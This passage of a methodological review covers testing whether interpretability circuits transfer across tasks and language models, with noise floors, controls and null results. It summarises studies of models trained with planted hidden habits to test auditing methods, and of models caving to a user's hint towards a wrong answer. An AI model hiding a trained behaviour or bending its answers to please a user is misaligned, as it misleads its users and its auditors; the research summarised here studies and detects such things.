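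Their results also show that comparing a raw average with a threshold can lead to accepting false claims. With 100 prompts, this common practice accepted claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time. With 2,000 prompts, the figure was still 16%. A score of 90.4% on a sample therefore doesn't establish that a substitute meets a 90% pass mark.

The case where $D^*$ is zero applies directly to substitutes. He, Wu and colleagues built two networks that give the same outputs with the same probabilities but work differently inside. No number of input-output tests at that point could tell them apart, but a recording from one internal unit did so in about 17 trials. By inference from the definition, a test of an unedited model with stored error terms also has an information distance of zero, because every substitute produces the same output. Such a test therefore can't support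 any pass mark.

He, Wu and colleagues fitted surrogate networks to small target networks and used them to calculate integrated information, a measure from a theory of consciousness that can change abruptly when a network changes very slightly. Even when the surrogates predicted the target's responses to interventions almost perfectly, the calculated value was off by more than 20% in 1% of fits. Circuit size can also change abruptly, because a tiny change in a head's effect can move a circuit across a threshold from two heads to three. A continuous score is therefore a safer basis for a pass mark than whether two models have circuits of the same size.

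### Agreement between seeds, dictionaries and methods

When no correct answer is known, one can check whether several substitutes lead to the same circuit. If they do, the circuit seems less likely to be an accident of one substitute. The strength of this evidence depends on what varied between the attempts.

One option is to train several SAEs on the same model, changing only the random seed. If the resulting circuits give conflicting predictions for the same intervention, at least one is wrong about the model. Agreement shows that the result doesn't depend on the seed, but it can't reveal a fault in the training method.

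Varying the seed of the original model tests something different, because the resulting models may work differently. He, Wu and colleagues trained 30 small recurrent networks on the same task, and all reached 100% accuracy. At one threshold, ten needed two hidden units to carry the answer, nineteen needed three and one needed four. The original GPT-2 Small needed three heads to identify indirect objects, while five models with the same architecture, trained with another recipe and different seeds, needed two. Disagreement between such models is therefore not evidence against a substitute.

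Repeated attempts can also agree on a wrong answer when they share an assumption. In one of He, Wu and colleagues' small networks, integrated information is 1.13 bits when all four units are equally reliable, but 0.33 bits when one is very slightly less reliable. They generated 256 datasets from a network with one less reliable unit and analysed them with a model that assumed equal reliability. The assumption, not the data, determined which of the two values the fits supported. Repeating the analysis on fresh data would therefore have reproduced the error.

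Substitutes can share errors for many reasons. Training cross-layer transcoders with the same sparsity penalty pushes them all towards skipping steps, whatever the seed. Circuit graphs that freeze attention all leave out changes in attention. Engels and colleagues found that large and small SAEs tend to fail on the same tokens, so agreement between SAEs of different sizes may only show that they miss the same things.

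The invented check from the discussion of controls passes 90% of good substitutes and 15% of bad ones. If, as before, half of all substitutes are good, and three such checks are independent, a substitute that passes all three has a 99.5% probability of being good. If instead 10% of bad substitutes have a flaw that none of the checks can detect, while each check still passes 15% of bad ones overall, the probability falls to about 88%, barely better than the 86% from one check.

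The most useful comparison is with a method that is likely to fail in different ways. Per-layer transcoders can't skip a layer as cross-layer ones can, so agreement between the two types on an intermediate step is stronger evidence than agreement between two cross-layer transcoders. An intervention in the original model, with attention free to change, is better still, because its result doesn't depend on the substitute's version of the later layers. The methods should also use different prompts where possible, since a shared template can cause the same error in all of them.

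Researchers also need a baseline for agreement. Li and Subramani found that circuits for different tasks shared most of their components, so an overlap of 80% between two circuits for the same task might be unremarkable. Researchers can get a baseline by measuring the overlap with a circuit for an unrelated task, found in the same way. As with the other pass marks, they should choose the methods and the required overlap before the transfer test, because afterwards they could always find some pair of methods that agree.

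## Measuring whether a circuit transfers

Once a substitute has met its pass mark, the researcher can test transfer by keeping the circuit fixed, changing the inputs or the model, and measuring how much of the behaviour the circuit still reproduces. The score needs a reference, such as the score of a circuit found directly on the new task. If the transferred circuit scores 0.6, that is a good result when the directly found circuit also scores 0.6, but a poor one when the directly found circuit scores 0.95.

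1. Find the circuit on the source task or model. Then freeze its components, its size, any substitutes, and the rule for replacing everything outside the circuit.
2. Score it on source prompts that played no part in finding it.
3. Run the full model and the empty circuit on the target. Check that the model can do the task and that the two scores are well apart.
4. Find a second circuit directly on the target, using the same method and size.
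5. Score both circuits on the same unseen target prompts, and compare the difference with the noise floor, which is the variation in the score when nothing relevant has changed.

If $C_i$ is the circuit found on data $D_i$, and $f$ is circuit faithfulness, the shortfall in transferring it to $D_j$ is

$$\Delta_{i\to j} = f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j)$$

The comparison comes from *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, which used only original models. Freezing the substitute as well is an inference from the earlier checks. Step 2 matters because if a circuit doesn't work on the task variant it came from, its failure elsewhere isn't evidence about transfer. In the same study, 17 of 59 circuits found with one discovery method scored below 0.3 on their own variant, and four of those scored zero or less.

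### A noise floor for task variants

The study used four tasks: identifying indirect objects, adding numbers, completing repeated sequences, and entity binding, in which the model must recall which object is in which box. The 32 variants of these tasks differed in the number of items, the wording, or the kind of label. For each variant, the study found a circuit using 600 prompts, keeping the 5% of edges with the largest estimated effects, and tested the circuit on 200 other prompts. There were 136 pairs of variants across GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

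To estimate the noise floor for a variant, the study drew two random resamples of its 200 test prompts and scored the variant's own circuit on both. It repeated this 2,000 times and took the 95th percentile of the absolute difference, $\epsilon_j$. A transfer fails if

$$\Delta_{i\to j} > \max(\epsilon_i, \epsilon_j)$$

The median floor was 5.6 percentage points of faithfulness, but individual floors ranged from 1.3 to 21.9 points. A single threshold for all tasks would therefore have been too strict for some and too lenient for others.

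Both circuits transferred in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. That makes 100 failures among 272 directions. If every pair of circuits were equally good, this rule would produce roughly seven failures by chance, so the choice of test prompts explains few of the 100.

However, the floor leaves out the noise from circuit discovery, because both resamples use the same circuit. The researcher could capture that noise too by finding a circuit on each half of the same variant's data and scoring both circuits on the same test prompts. If the test uses a substitute, the researcher could also train a second substitute with a different seed and repeat the search.

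The rule also sets no upper limit on a circuit's score. In Qwen2.5, the circuit for prompts with eight objects scored 1.98 on prompts with two, where the direct circuit scored 1.11. This counts as a successful transfer, although the circuit's effect was almost twice the full model's. Success is also easy when the reference circuit scores poorly. The circuit for three objects scored only 0.41 on its own variant, and all six circuits for other numbers of objects scored higher there. A paper should therefore report both scores along with the shortfall, and treat a score far above 1 as a departure from the model's behaviour.

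One variant had only two boxes, with colours instead of letters. Qwen2.5 chose the right object 57% of the time, and the full model scored almost the same as the empty circuit, so the denominator of $f$ was close to zero. In an invented example where the full model scores 0.6 logits and the empty circuit 0.5, a change of 0.1 logits in the circuit's score moves $f$ by 1. The variant's own circuit scored 0.57, the circuit for lettered boxes scored 2.49, and the noise floor was about 122 points. The study excluded this pair. Step 3 catches a near-zero denominator before the researcher computes any ratio.

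### Why overlapping edges do not settle the question

Two circuits can share many edges and still fail to transfer, so comparing their edges can't replace the test. The usual measure of overlap is Jaccard similarity, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either. The seven pairs that failed in both directions had similarities between 0.30 and 0.48, which for circuits of equal size means they shared about 46% to 65% of their edges. Random circuits of that size would have a similarity of 0.026, and circuits from two halves of the same variant had 0.58.

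These pairs therefore failed despite having much in common. Changing people's names to letters caused failure in both directions in all three models. In GPT-2, the circuit for names scored 0.56 on letters, where the direct circuit scored 0.83, and the circuit for letters scored 0.60 on names, where the direct circuit scored 0.73. The other failures involved a distracting sentence in Llama and the position of the queried object in Llama and Qwen2.5. One shortfall was only 5.9 points. Across all 136 pairs, the median similarity was 0.54 when both directions succeeded and 0.55 when only one did, so overlap couldn't distinguish these two outcomes.

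The opposite mistake is to assume that circuits with different edges must work differently. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with a copying task. The model sees a sequence of unrelated words, then some other words, then the start of the first sequence again, and has to supply the word that came next the first time. They drew the words from four frequency bands in the training data, plus a control condition that sampled words according to their frequency. With three separate draws per condition for each of five Pythia models, they obtained 75 circuits.

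The circuits for different bands had different edges, and the circuits for rare words were larger. But the edges specific to one band also helped on the others. In the four larger models, the edges shared by most bands alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Makou and colleagues swapped internal activations between bands and found them interchangeable. Repeated searches within a single band also gave different circuits that did the same job. A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement gave a similar result.

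A negative result like this needs a positive control. Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to switch between two rules depending on a cue, either copying a word from the prompt or ignoring the prompt and recalling a memorised answer. In six of these models, direct ablation confirmed that the rules depended on different components. The circuit analysis detected the difference in both structure and function, so it can find separate mechanisms when they exist. It could still miss small effects in the copying experiment, where it had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage only if the advantage was at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the model.

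Several circuits can support a single prediction. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, searched a small language model for sets of neurons and attention channels that could produce the model's next token while everything else at that position was set to zero. He ran the search from two starting points. When both searches succeeded, the sets they found had a Jaccard similarity of 0.31, and a fifth of the pairs shared no components.

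These results are compatible with the seven failed pairs. Changing word frequency leaves the copying rule the same, but changing names to letters or moving the queried object may require a different computation. In both cases, a transfer test was needed to determine whether the circuit transferred.

A circuit can also appear to transfer because the source data already contain examples like the target, so the search joins two mechanisms together. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* reports that a circuit found on an equal mixture of addition and entity binding in Llama scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, while the circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on entity binding. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% appeared in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the entity-binding one. In GPT-2, when indirect-object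 prompts made up 30% of the mixture, the circuit reached 88% of a dedicated circuit's score on that task. Researchers should remove target-like prompts from the source data before the search.

### Scoring edges instead of whole components

A circuit's score also depends on what the researcher leaves intact. Edge-level scoring keeps only the connections the search selected. Source-level scoring keeps every outgoing connection of any component with at least one selected connection. If an attention head has 40 outgoing connections and the circuit contains one of them, source-level scoring also keeps the other 39.

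Makou and colleagues found that source-level scoring raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Source-level scoring also cannot distinguish two circuits that use the same heads but different edges, so each will seem to transfer perfectly to the other's task. The main score for a claim about connections should be edge-level.

The same caution probably applies to circuits made of SAE or transcoder features. Keeping a feature with all its outgoing effects tests whether the feature matters, but gives little evidence about whether the arrows in the circuit diagram are right. Makou and colleagues did not study features, and leave open whether feature circuits are as interchangeable as theirs.

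### What to write in place of removed components

Researchers can replace the components outside the circuit with zeros, averages, values from another input (resampling), or a constant chosen to minimise the model's loss. Li and Subramani point out that zero is arbitrary, since there is no reason to expect it to be a neutral state for a component, so they reran their main experiments with averages.

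When Oskin kept a selected set of components and replaced the rest, the model kept its original prediction in 33% of cases with zeros as replacements, 5% with averages and 3% with resampled values. When he instead removed the important components and kept the rest, the results for the three types of replacement differed by at most seven percentage points.

The choice of replacement values matters more when a test keeps only a few components than when it removes a few. This is probably because keeping a few means replacing nearly the whole model, so the replacement values make up most of what later layers receive. Removing a few large contributions has much the same effect whatever replaces them. Zeros also remove the support for competing tokens. In another of Oskin's experiments, 12% of predictions survived when he zeroed every component at the position. Circuit faithfulness is measured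 with the keep-only kind of test, so it is sensitive to the choice of replacement values.

The figures come from one small model that Oskin trained himself, so they may not hold elsewhere. They also concern a fixed set of components. He then searched for new sufficient sets under a more realistic background, filling the gaps with a linear prediction of what each layer normally passes on. The median size was 18 components, compared with 16 when he filled the gaps with zeros, so small sufficient sets existed under both backgrounds.

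Some results are also stable across replacement values. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks attention heads by how likely they are to act as backups, taking over when other heads fail. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, its ranking was stable whether the replacements were zeros, averages, resampled values, or random values with the same mean and spread as the real ones. However, a transfer test depends on the scores, which can all change even when the ranking stays the same.

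When the replacement is random, *Conditional Co-Ablation* draws it once for each head and uses it in both conditions it compares. A transfer test can likewise use the same draws for the transferred and direct circuits, so that a lucky draw doesn't favour one of them.

Averages also cause a problem in transfer tests because they carry information about the dataset they came from. For example, an average over sentences with singular subjects may itself favour "is". Li and Subramani average over altered prompts from the target task. Using the target's averages for both circuits and for the empty circuit keeps the comparison fair. Reporting the shortfall under two replacement rules also helps, since a transfer that succeeds only when the replacement values are zeros is weak evidence.

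### Transferring a circuit to a larger model

To transfer circuits between models of different sizes, Shao and colleagues learn the matrix $W$ described earlier, which predicts importance scores $\hat{s}_L$ for the larger model's components. They call the method Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment (DFA), and its training has four steps:

1. Turn each predicted score into a number between 0 and 1, $m_j = \sigma(\hat{s}_{L,j})$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function.
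2. Run the larger model on a clean prompt and on a corrupted one that lacks the information needed for the task.
3. Mix the two activations of every component $j$ according to $m_j$:

$$\tilde{A}_j = m_j A_j^{\text{clean}} + (1-m_j)A_j^{\text{corrupt}}$$

4. Adjust $W$ to reduce

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{\text{clean}}\,\|\,P_{\text{mixed}}\big) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} m_j$$

The first term rewards restoring the larger model's clean output. The second penalises keeping many components, since keeping all $n$ would trivially restore the output. Training never uses a circuit found in the larger model.

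Shao and colleagues score the result by keeping different proportions of the highest-ranked components, measuring faithfulness each time, and taking the area under the curve. They compare this with direct attribution, which uses the larger model's own gradients to estimate the importance of its components. In the "zero-shot" setting, they train $W$ on five tasks and test it on the sixth. The table gives the results for transfer from Llama-3 1B to 3B. The last column is a control in which they shuffle the smaller model's scores among its components before applying $W$.

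| Task | Direct attribution | Zero-shot transfer | Shuffled source scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Addition | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Subtraction | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| ARC-Easy (science questions) | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder ones) | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Average | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.30 |

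An untrained random $W$ scored 0.25 on every task, which is probably the lowest score that a useless ranking gets. If the two largest circuits on the curve are half the model and the whole model, a ranking that recovers nothing until every component is present would have an area of exactly 0.25, from the triangle between those two points. A score of 0.25 would then mean that the circuit recovered nothing.

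Shao and colleagues label direct attribution "gold" and an upper bound, but the transferred circuits score higher on average. They can because the gold circuit is itself an estimate of which components matter, and here the estimate was sometimes bad. On addition and subtraction, the gold circuit scored 0.26 and 0.25, no better than the random map. Those two tasks account for the transferred circuits' whole advantage, since over the other four, direct attribution averages 0.44 and zero-shot transfer 0.41.

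They suggest that attribution works less well in larger models, so a small model can supply a cleaner signal. Their other results don't fit this well, because direct attribution improved with size in this family, averaging 0.31 in the 1B model, 0.38 in the 3B model and 0.73 in the 8B model. A simpler explanation is that it happened to fail on arithmetic in the 3B model. A researcher who finds a negative shortfall should therefore suspect the reference first and look for a better one with another method, since the choice of method can matter a great deal. In Makou and colleagues' three largest models, a gradient-based method recovered 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy, while a method that tests edges by patching recovered 79% to 99% with circuits of the same size.

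"Zero-shot" also needs qualification, because every task except indirect object identification has a close relative in the set. The training tasks include subtraction when the test task is addition, and ARC-Challenge when it is ARC-Easy. On indirect object identification, the transferred circuit scored 0.31, a small gain over 0.25.

The controls support the claim that $W$ has learned something about how the two models correspond. Permuting its columns reduced the average to 0.27, and a fixed map that matches layers by relative depth scored 0.25 throughout. Shuffling the source scores also hurt performance, but on ARC-Easy the score fell only from 0.47 to 0.40, so about two thirds of the gain over 0.25 remained without the right source circuit. Another useful control would be to give $W$ the source circuit for a different task. If the score stayed about as high, $W$ would be supplying components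 that help on most tasks. This is plausible, given how much Li and Subramani's circuits for different tasks overlapped.

Shao and colleagues also tried replacing $W$ with a small neural network, which is a more flexible map. This raised the average from 0.38 to 0.50 when they trained and tested on the same task, but lowered it from 0.44 to 0.32 in the zero-shot setting. A flexible map can learn to build a good circuit for its training tasks without learning a correspondence that holds beyond those tasks.

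Zero-shot transfer scored much lower in the model pair where direct attribution scored higher. From Llama-3 1B to 8B, transfer averaged 0.46 and direct attribution 0.73. From Qwen-2.5 0.5B to 1.5B, they averaged 0.29 and 0.82. Shao and colleagues also report recovery as the transferred score divided by the direct one, which overstates weak results because it doesn't subtract the 0.25 from either score. On multiple-choice questions in the Qwen pair, their best transferred circuit scored 0.30, compared with 1.07 for direct attribution, which they report as 28% recovery. Subtracting 0.25 from both scores reduces recovery to 6%.

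### Carrying a sparse autoencoder to another model

A researcher may also want to transfer a circuit of SAE features without training a new SAE for the second model. One way is model stitching, which fits a map between the two models' activations on the same text. Let $h_S$ and $h_T$ be the source and target activations for the same token. The researcher fits two affine maps, which are linear maps plus a constant:

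$$h_T \approx A h_S + c, \qquad h_S \approx B h_T + d$$

The second map carries a target activation back to the source model's space, as $u = Bh_T + d$. The source SAE reconstructs $u$, and the first map carries the reconstruction forward. A feature with direction $v_i$ in the source model then has direction $Av_i$ in the target. The total error splits exactly into two parts:

$$h_T - \hat{h}_T = \big[h_T - (Au + c)\big] + A\big[u - \text{SAE}(u)\big]$$

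The first bracket is the error from the round trip through the maps, which remains even if the SAE is perfect. The second is the SAE's own error after the forward map. The round trip can lose a lot when the target model is wider than the source. If the source activation has 2,048 dimensions and the target has 3,072, the result can vary in at most 2,048 directions, however well the maps fit. How much this matters depends on whether the behaviour uses the missing directions.

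The map is therefore a second approximation on top of the SAE. Following the formula, the researcher can check it separately by running the target model on the task three times: unchanged, with the round trip alone, and with the round trip and the SAE. If the average logit differences are 3.0, 2.1 and 1.9, the maps account for 0.9 of the 1.1 logits lost, and a better SAE would recover little of the loss. The researcher should fit the maps on general text, because fitting them to the transfer prompts could let them learn the task.

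A close fit between activations doesn't show that a feature has the same role in both models. The consequence test that *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* applied to its Pythia maps can check this. The researcher changes the feature along $v_i$ in the source model and along $Av_i$ in the target, then checks whether the behaviour changes in the same way in both.

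## Reading null and positive results

Suppose a researcher tests a circuit found on one task on a second task, inside a substituted model. On the second task, the original model scores 3.0 logits, the substituted model 1.2 and the transferred circuit 1.0. Both models score 0 on corrupted prompts. The circuit therefore reaches 33% of the original model's score, which looks like a failure, but 83% of the substituted model's score, which looks like a success.

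### What each percentage supports

The share of the behaviour that survived the substitution links the two figures:

$$\frac{1.0}{3.0} = \frac{1.2}{3.0}\times\frac{1.0}{1.2}, \qquad 0.33 = 0.40\times 0.83$$

The 83% is evidence that the circuit reproduces most of what the substituted model can still do on the new task. The 33% measures how much of the original model's behaviour on that task has a readable account. It is poor evidence against transfer, because the substitution caused 1.8 logits of the 2.0-logit loss and removing everything outside the circuit caused only 0.2. But the 83% doesn't show that the original model uses this circuit on the new task. It would be the same if the original model had scored 30, and the 60% of the original score lost in the substitution may have depended on a different mechanism.

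Either percentage can also arise in quite different circumstances:

| Original model | Substituted model | Circuit | Share of original | Share of substituted | Main source of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 33% | 83% | The substitution |
| 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 33% | 33% | The circuit |
| 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 83% | 83% | Little loss |

The two percentages differ because the substitution damaged the behaviour. A substitute that keeps only 40% of the behaviour should have failed its equivalence margin before the transfer test. If the substituted model had scored 2.8, the percentages would have been 33% and 36%, and it would hardly matter which one was used.

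The researcher should measure the corrupted baseline in both models, since a damaged model may favour one answer even without the relevant information. If the substituted model scored 0.6 on corrupted prompts, the circuit's share of its behaviour would be 0.4/0.6, or 67%. The noise floor also needs the same denominator as the score, because a gap of 0.1 logits between the transferred circuit and one found directly on the target is 3 percentage points on the original model's scale but 8 on the substituted model's.

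### Null results that the target model made likely

Some null results are weak evidence about a mechanism because the target had little chance to show it. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) studies how language models respond to a hint towards a wrong answer, such as "I think the answer is B." The paper counts a model as caving when it answers correctly without the hint but switches to the hinted answer when the hint is added.

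One study compared Llama-3.1-8B before and after its training as an assistant, using items that both versions answered correctly without a hint. In plain text, 173 items qualified, and the base model caved to the hint on 75% of them and the assistant on 58%. In chat format, only 40 items qualified, because the base model rarely answered correctly even without the hint. Base models from four families, including Llama, got only 11% to 16% of the unhinted questions right in that format. On those 40 items, the base model never caved and the assistant caved on 48%, which made it seem that assistant training had created the behaviour. The base model's null result came from the chat format, and a circuit tested on the base model in that format could have failed for the same reason.

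A null result can be precise and still uninformative. Gupta, Zhang and Jin also compared models before and after a final stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. The hint had a larger effect after this stage in 12 of 13 comparisons. The exception was a model with 70 billion parameters, where the effect changed by −0.001, with an interval of ±0.002. But the released training update for that model changed its weights only 1/45 as much as the update for the 8-billion-parameter version. They conclude that the result is little evidence about reinforcement learning at that size. By the same reasoning, a circuit that transfers between two nearly identical checkpoints has passed a very easy test.

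### A circuit that seems to be missing from a small model

In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, the substitute was an obvious possible cause of a null result. An AI agent with a memory makes separate calls to a language model to extract facts from a conversation (Write), to add, update or delete stored facts (Manage), and to answer from the facts it retrieves (Read). The study traced circuits of transcoder features for each operation in Qwen-3 models of four sizes. It zeroed the ten most recurrent features of each circuit and measured the change in the probability of the model's top token. The causal gap is the difference between this change and the change after zeroing random active features from the same layers.

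| Model | Write gap | Manage gap | Read gap | Top-1 agreement with the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.004 | 0.259 | 0.012 | 98.7% |
| 4B | 0.697 | 0.417 | 0.374 | 97.3% |
| 8B | 0.224 | 0.172 | 0.142 | 97.3% |
| 14B | 0.351 | 0.048 | 0.146 | 98.7% |

At 0.6B, the confidence intervals for Write and Read include zero. The study concludes that small models can make decisions about memories before they can reliably extract or use the facts in them. It traced each model's circuits separately, so it compares models rather than testing transfer, but the null result raises the same problem. If the smallest model's transcoders were worse than the others, its circuits could have seemed to be missing.

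To check that the substitution preserved the model's behaviour, the study compared the original and substituted models on 50 prompts per operation at each model size. At 0.6B, the average KL divergence was 0.0004 and the top tokens matched 98.7% of the time. The study concludes that this rules out transcoder quality as an explanation.

Fifty prompts per operation is a small sample, but it is enough to rule out a gross failure. An agreement of 98.7% over 150 prompts presumably means 148 matches. If both mismatches came from Write, agreement there would be 96%, and the true mismatch rate could be as high as 14%. Even a 14% mismatch rate would be unlikely to explain why the gap is 0.004 when the next larger model's is 0.697.

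More seriously, the study's description of the fidelity check does not specify whether the check included the error terms used in the local replacement model for circuit tracing. If it did, those terms guarantee the agreement. Without them, a divergence of 0.0004 would be remarkable with all 28 MLPs replaced, although very predictable prompts could also produce a low figure.

Even without error terms, matching outputs would not show that the transcoders had captured the computation in a form that ablation could detect. The 0.6B model recalled 54% of the facts in the full memory pipeline, so it must extract them somehow. Zeroing the Write and Read features that carried 80% of the attribution still left recall at 53.6%. The extraction may run through attention, which was held fixed, or through many weak features. Lamsiyah and colleagues add that redundant pathways can make a feature dispensable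 under ablation even though the model uses it.

Several other results support the study's interpretation. The Manage gap at 0.6B shows that the test can detect an effect with these transcoders. The 14B model used the same sparser type of transcoder as the 0.6B model and had a clear Write gap, so the transcoder type alone doesn't explain the null result. Gemma 3 models, with separately trained transcoders, showed a similar order. At 1B, the gaps were 0.06 for Write and 0.05 for Read, compared with 0.27 for Manage.

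But the null result depended on the kind of Write operation. The main experiments used mem0, a memory system that stores facts as sentences. With A-MEM, which also stores keywords and tags, the 0.6B model did have a detectable Write circuit. The study therefore limits its conclusion about the order to mem0.

The number of ablated features may matter too. In the 8B model, the Write gap grew from 0.224 with ten features to 0.358 with 100, and in the 14B model it grew from 0.351 to 0.426 with 50. The study's main comparison of ablation sizes leaves out the 0.6B model, whose features were spread over ten layers. The best next experiment would be to repeat that comparison in the 0.6B model, ablating features in the original model and leaving attention free to change.

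The upper limit of the interval for Write is 0.011, so the current data support the claim that zeroing these ten features changes the top token's probability by at most about one percentage point more than zeroing random features does. This claim is much weaker than saying the small model has no circuit for extracting facts.

Other findings about model size may depend on the same substitutes. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026), the source of the Qwen-3 transcoders, reports that larger Qwen-3 models are better at representing a word in advance and preparing the text that leads to it. If the transcoders for small models missed important features, both abilities would seem to emerge at larger model sizes than they do. Agreement between the two studies is therefore not independent evidence.

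### Null results from a noisy test

A test can also be too noisy to detect an effect. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested which interpretability methods could reveal a model's habit from prompts unrelated to it. They trained small language models to have harmless habits, such as favouring Italian food or bringing up submarines in military discussions. Researchers call models made for such tests model organisms.

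For the SAE test, Szablewski and colleagues used 12 variants of Gemma 3 1B and ranked features by how much their activation rose during training. A language model then judged which of the top 150 features had labels relevant to the habit. To estimate the noise floor, they applied the judge for one habit to models trained on the other, fitted a distribution to the resulting scores and took its 95th percentile.

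Only one of the 12 variants cleared its noise floor, with 6.2% of its features relevant against a floor of 5.7%. If each variant had an independent 5% chance of clearing its floor by luck, at least one would do so 46% of the time. Szablewski and colleagues reported the SAE results in an appendix rather than in their main findings because the noise floor left little valid signal.

This was a sensible decision, but it doesn't mean that SAEs can't detect the habits. All five submarine variants scored above the floor on prompts about military topics, though a researcher would have to know the topic in advance to choose such prompts. The floors were also uncertain, because each was fitted to only seven scores. Some were higher than every score used to fit them, while others were lower than several.

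The SAE was used only to read the model's activations, not to replace them, so it could not have damaged the behaviour. It could still have missed the habit, because an SAE trained before the model's extra training might leave a new feature in its error term. Szablewski and colleagues report no reconstruction check for the SAE test. Measuring the reconstruction error on the trained variants would help to show whether the SAE failed to capture the habit or the labels and the judge failed to identify it.

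They also got a false positive when they ranked features by activation alone, without subtracting the earlier model's values. Even the model without the habit scored above the floor on prompts about the habit's topic. A transfer study can check for false positives in the same way, by running its test on a model known to lack the behaviour.

Szablewski and colleagues' main results show that a positive control can make a test look more sensitive than it is. They adjusted training so that models showed a given habit about equally often, but some models were still much easier to interpret than others. In one test on the submarine models, they converted the activation differences caused by training into token probabilities. At the same layer, tokens relevant to the habit had a total probability of 0.034 in one variant and 0.687 in another. If a researcher's only positive control resembles the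 second variant, a null result on a natural behaviour may still come from an insensitive test.

### A group of neurons that transfers without carrying the answer

A set of components can transfer well because it has little to do with the task's content. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave Qwen3-0.6B ten two-choice questions about capital cities. For each question, he selected 12 MLP neurons whose removal lowered the logit difference between the right and wrong answers, which he calls the margin.

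Setting the 12 neurons to zero lowered the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The separate effects of the original 12 added up almost exactly to their joint effect. Zeroing a group chosen on the first ten questions lowered the margin by 24% on ten new ones, and zeroing random neurons again had almost no effect. By the usual standards, these results would count as a successful transfer.

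Yavuz then replaced the neurons' values with those from other capital questions. The margin barely changed, whether or not the other question had the same correct option letter. The neurons were almost constant across questions, typically varying by 0.12 around values of about 2.5. Zeroing them removed a nearly constant signal that the answer depended on, and there was no evidence that they carried information about a particular city.

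The transfer result therefore correctly describes what happens when someone zeroes these neurons, but it doesn't support the claim that they form a circuit for recalling capitals. They may help with the answer format or with something else that all the questions share. The replacement test cannot distinguish these possibilities, because a signal meaning "this is a question about capitals" would also stay constant across the questions. Using replacement values from questions on another subject in the same format would help.

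A second experiment shows more specific transfer. Yavuz used questions with an intermediate step, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The answer is Scar, and the intermediate step is Simba. He replaced the values of 12 neurons with their values from a simpler question whose answer was Simba. Across three models from different families, this reversed the preference between the final and intermediate answers in 28 of 32 cases, while copying the values of random neurons never did.

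The same neurons had similar effects on rephrased versions of a question but little effect on other questions. The median effect was between 1.5 and 1.9 on the group's own question and between 0.09 and 0.18 on others, where 1 means that the margin fell to zero. But copying values from an unrelated two-step question also lowered the margin, by a median of 85% to 92%, so part of the effect was general disruption.

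This is a pilot study by a single author. It used at most 11 two-step questions per model, and the models had no more than 1.7 billion parameters. Each question had only one random group as a control, and all interventions were at the last token of the prompt. The neurons belonged to the original models, so no substitute was involved. Still, the replacement test would take little extra work in a study of SAE or transcoder features. If values from other prompts work as well as the right ones, the result does not support a claim that the features carry information specific to the prompt.

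### When a random control works as well

The random-baseline problem appeared in a different form when Gupta, Zhang and Jin tried to explain why reinforcement learning made hints more effective. They took one checkpoint from before reinforcement learning and one from after. On each prompt, they ran one checkpoint with the other's attention patterns in six middle layers and kept everything else unchanged. They measured how far the swap moved the hint's effect towards the other checkpoint's level, where 0 means no movement and 1 means all the way.

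The swap moved the effect by 0.72 and 0.73 in the two directions for Tulu-3-8B, and by 0.61 and 0.62 for OLMo-2-7B. Swapping in a checkpoint's own patterns left its logits unchanged to four decimal places on a check prompt, so the swapping code did not cause the movement.

A specificity rule set in advance required the middle layers to move the effect more than twice as far as the strongest control set. Control sets could not include the middle layers or the layers with heads that read the hinted option. In Tulu-3 the middle layers did not meet this rule, because two random control sets moved the effect by 0.63 to 0.74, about as much as the middle layers did.

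Both of those sets contained layer 17, which has a head that helps write the hinted answer into the output. Swapping this layer alone moved the effect by 0.68 and 0.64. Gupta, Zhang and Jin therefore specified a second test whose random sets also excluded layer 17. None of the 20 new sets for each model moved the effect by as much as 0.3 in either direction.

The second test supports a revised claim that the difference runs largely through a region including the middle layers and, in Tulu-3, layer 17. It doesn't support the original claim about the middle layers alone. The test is also not independent confirmation, because the reason for excluding layer 17 came from the same questions the test used.

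Gupta, Zhang and Jin also tried two kinds of hint that they had not used to choose the layers. Reinforcement learning had made a measurable difference in three of the four combinations of model and hint, and in those three the swap moved the effect by 0.48 to 0.78. Of 48 control results, 45 were smaller than 0.3 in size and the largest was 0.47. These results are encouraging, but the researchers had replaced a stricter rule for these controls after an initial run failed it.

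The paper lists 13 rules that the results did not meet, which makes the evidence much easier to judge. The rules come from a project log without external timestamps, so readers cannot verify when the researchers wrote them. A transfer study could avoid this weakness by registering its rules publicly. If a random control succeeds, the study should report this as a failure, look for what the control shares with the circuit, and test the explanation on new prompts.

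### Deciding what to claim

The following table, inferred from the studies discussed here, combines the behaviour check, the mechanism check and the transfer result. It assumes that the target model can do the task and that a positive control has worked. "Positive" means that the circuit scores well above the corrupted baseline and falls short of a directly found circuit by no more than the noise floor. "Null" means that the data rule out transfer of a size chosen in advance.

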